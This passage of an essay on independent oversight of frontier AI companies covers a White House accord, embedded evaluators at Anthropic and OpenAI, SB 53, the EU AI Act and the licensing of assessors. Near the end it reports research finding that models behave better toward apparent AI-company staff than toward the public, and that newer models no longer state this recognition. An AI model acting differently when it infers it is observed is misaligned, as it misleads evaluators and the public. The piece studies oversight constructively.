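Only the third layer is a third-party assessment, and it is voluntary like the others. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

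*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The commitment on board oversight is weaker still, since the companies only "will aim" to have a committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

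A company could therefore meet the commitment by signing a contract on December 31 with a firm that examines one minor control. Desai's main complaint is that the accord calls for independent assessment without defining who is qualified to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if companies had to use accredited assessors, but the accord does lack these definitions. The definition of independence matters because the Gujarat auditors were also nominally independent.

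The best defence of the accord is that detailed rules would have taken much longer. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and public deadlines at least let outsiders see who misses them. Avoiding delay is a good reason to start without a full definition of independence, but a weaker reason for companies to keep their assessors' terms private, since each company could publish the contract, fee and scope on the day it hires an assessor.

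### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic went further than the accord required. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had begun to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

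Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

METR's first large report after the announcement shows how much redaction can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

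According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This right was broader than the narrow categories, perhaps because the work began two months before Anthropic announced them. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers can therefore learn METR's conclusions, but they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic for much of the reasoning.

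Access still revealed something the public could not have found out alone. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

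In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Publishing a disagreement like this is better evidence of an assessor's independence than any contract, although METR can't make Anthropic act on it.

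OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay can matter as much as a redaction. If a report on a dangerous fault appears a month after a model's release, users can learn of the fault, but too late for anyone to consider it when judging whether OpenAI should release the model. Using four assessors makes it less likely that they all miss the same problem, but METR works with both companies, so its blind spots would affect both.

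Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. A firm that invests on that scale will have the staff to do the work, but it will also have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company that gives it access.

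### Can they stay independent?

Chiodo worries that evaluators who work inside an AI company will become friends with its staff and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law whom Krywko also interviewed, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Both also distrust the redactions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has ruled out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Edwards expects companies to decide what to redact for political and commercial reasons.

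SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants, and also objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but banks cannot remove those examiners.

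METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of the company's models, so it does not face the financial pressure that corrupted the Gujarat audits. But an evaluator whose whole project depends on working inside the company has a reason to avoid findings that might end its access. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and an evaluator who works on the company's laptops already depends on it operationally to some extent.

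A contract could solve part of the problem. Anthropic could guarantee access for a fixed period, say two years, and promise to publish its reasons if it ended the arrangement early. Evaluators could also rotate between companies, as the Gujarat auditors did under random assignment. But a team that leaves after three months takes its knowledge of the company with it.

Other critics object to evaluators' beliefs and personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked individuals at METR for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many people in it worry about catastrophe from AI. One lead investigator of the July break-in at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied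 that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small, and that people who have built frontier models are well suited to evaluating them.

Other work on oversight also shows how small the field is. One writer of a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law has joined Anthropic since finishing their part in it, and one of its advisers has likewise joined OpenAI.

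Evaluators who fear AI may exaggerate its dangers, and those who depend on a developer may play them down. METR found that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, which does not suggest exaggeration, though a single finding proves little. The better protection is to have people with different beliefs examine the same evidence, which they cannot do if it is heavily redacted. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. These developers would have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but also a strong motive to exaggerate them, and few companies would show a competitor their best work.

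A government evaluator does not depend on companies but may depend on politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House wants companies to press ahead and project optimism, officials who report to it may hesitate to deliver bad news.

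### Checks required by law

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, which can fine them up to $1 million per violation. They must also disclose how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains why California's SB 53 relies on AI companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies powers to verify what they say. Companies hold most of the expertise, and AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad practice, but waiting to legislate leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. So far, government verification is less developed than the company-led part of this approach,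 and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. For many uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the developer carries out this check itself. The X-ray tool gets an outside check because it is a medical device that already needs one. The manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body to do this, an organisation that a national government approves and supervises. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this body can examine the training data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, ask for access to the model.

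These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, the X-ray tool still has to pass the older assessment for medical devices.

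| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | What the assessor examines | Who sees the findings | What a bad finding leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Whether the company's controls work | A committee of the company's board | The committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR but does not pay it | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | The public, after Anthropic's redactions | Public criticism |
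| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI chose them | An agreed scope | The public, possibly after redactions and a delay | Public criticism |
| SB 53 | No outside assessor required | Not applicable | The state and the public see the company's own reports | Fines if the company breaks the law |
| EU rules for medical devices | The manufacturer, from a list of approved bodies | Documents, data and, if necessary, the model | Mainly the manufacturer and the authorities | The manufacturer cannot sell the product |

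The European system has the strongest consequences, while the American companies' evaluators have the best access. None of the five arrangements adopts the Gujarat reform that stopped companies from choosing their own auditors.

### Should assessors need a licence?

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, whereas doctors and accountants have to qualify before they practise. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market and says the quality of their services is unclear. The organisations that issue existing certificates in AI assurance are not accredited by the national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites a warning that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could lead to harm.

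The government compared three remedies: certifying individual assessors, certifying the procedures they use, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to begin with individuals and planned a consortium that would spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics and identifying the skills assessors need and the information they need from developers. Professional certification would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. In the roadmap, the government also promised £11 million for new assessment methods, with applications opening in spring 2026.

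This is a slow start for a market already worth about £1 billion, but the government had reasons for caution. Experts have not agreed on the best way to test AI, so certifying a procedure could suggest a consensus that does not exist. Certification is also slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for cybersecurity products, it took six months to a year on average, and the cost put many firms off. The X-ray tool could go through several versions in that time, and a small company with a better tool might never be able to afford certification.

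Licensing people avoids some of this, since a good statistician can adapt when the software changes. *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, researchers and campaign groups, recommends regular tests of competence, public registers of members, and procedures for complaints and whistleblowers. Professional bodies should publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases and be able to strike members off. Once insurers offer suitable policies, assessors should also have to carry professional indemnity cover, which pays clients if bad advice costs them money.

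Besides compensating clients, insurance could give insurers a reason to check assessors' work and charge careless firms more, since insurers would have to pay for assessors' mistakes. A licence on its own does less, because it shows only that someone is able to do a good audit. The Gujarat auditors who worked under both systems had the same skills in each, but they told the truth more often when the terms rewarded it.

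### When an audit measures the wrong thing

A competent and independent assessor can still look at the wrong thing. In her 2002 lecture *Called to Account*, O'Neill argued that institutions often choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure and control, even when they are poor measures of quality. Professionals then work towards the indicators and spend time documenting their work instead of helping patients or pupils.

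An auditor at the invented hospital might check that a radiologist completes a form for each of the five cleared X-rays rechecked every day. The hospital could score 100% even if the radiologist glances at each image for two seconds. If each form took ten minutes, the forms would take the radiologist 50 minutes a day.

O'Neill wanted to keep accountability, but with professionals answering to independent people who have the time and knowledge to judge the substance of their work. For the X-ray tool, checkers would count how many people with a clear report turned out to have disease, and hide a few X-rays with known tumours among those being rechecked. Both checks are harder to fake than a form, though the first takes a year or more to give a result.

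AI systems are harder to evaluate when their behaviour depends on who is testing them. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they infer the user is. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they identified as employees of AI companies. An embedded evaluator who tests a model through a staff account may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public gets. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

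Chiodo's remedy is to sample how a model behaves when it has no indication that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past conversations do not let evaluators anticipate new problems. An assessor of the hospital's chat assistant could use ordinary patients' conversations to learn how it usually behaves, and invented emergencies to learn what it might do in situations no patient has yet faced. The assessor should run the invented emergencies from an ordinary patient's account.
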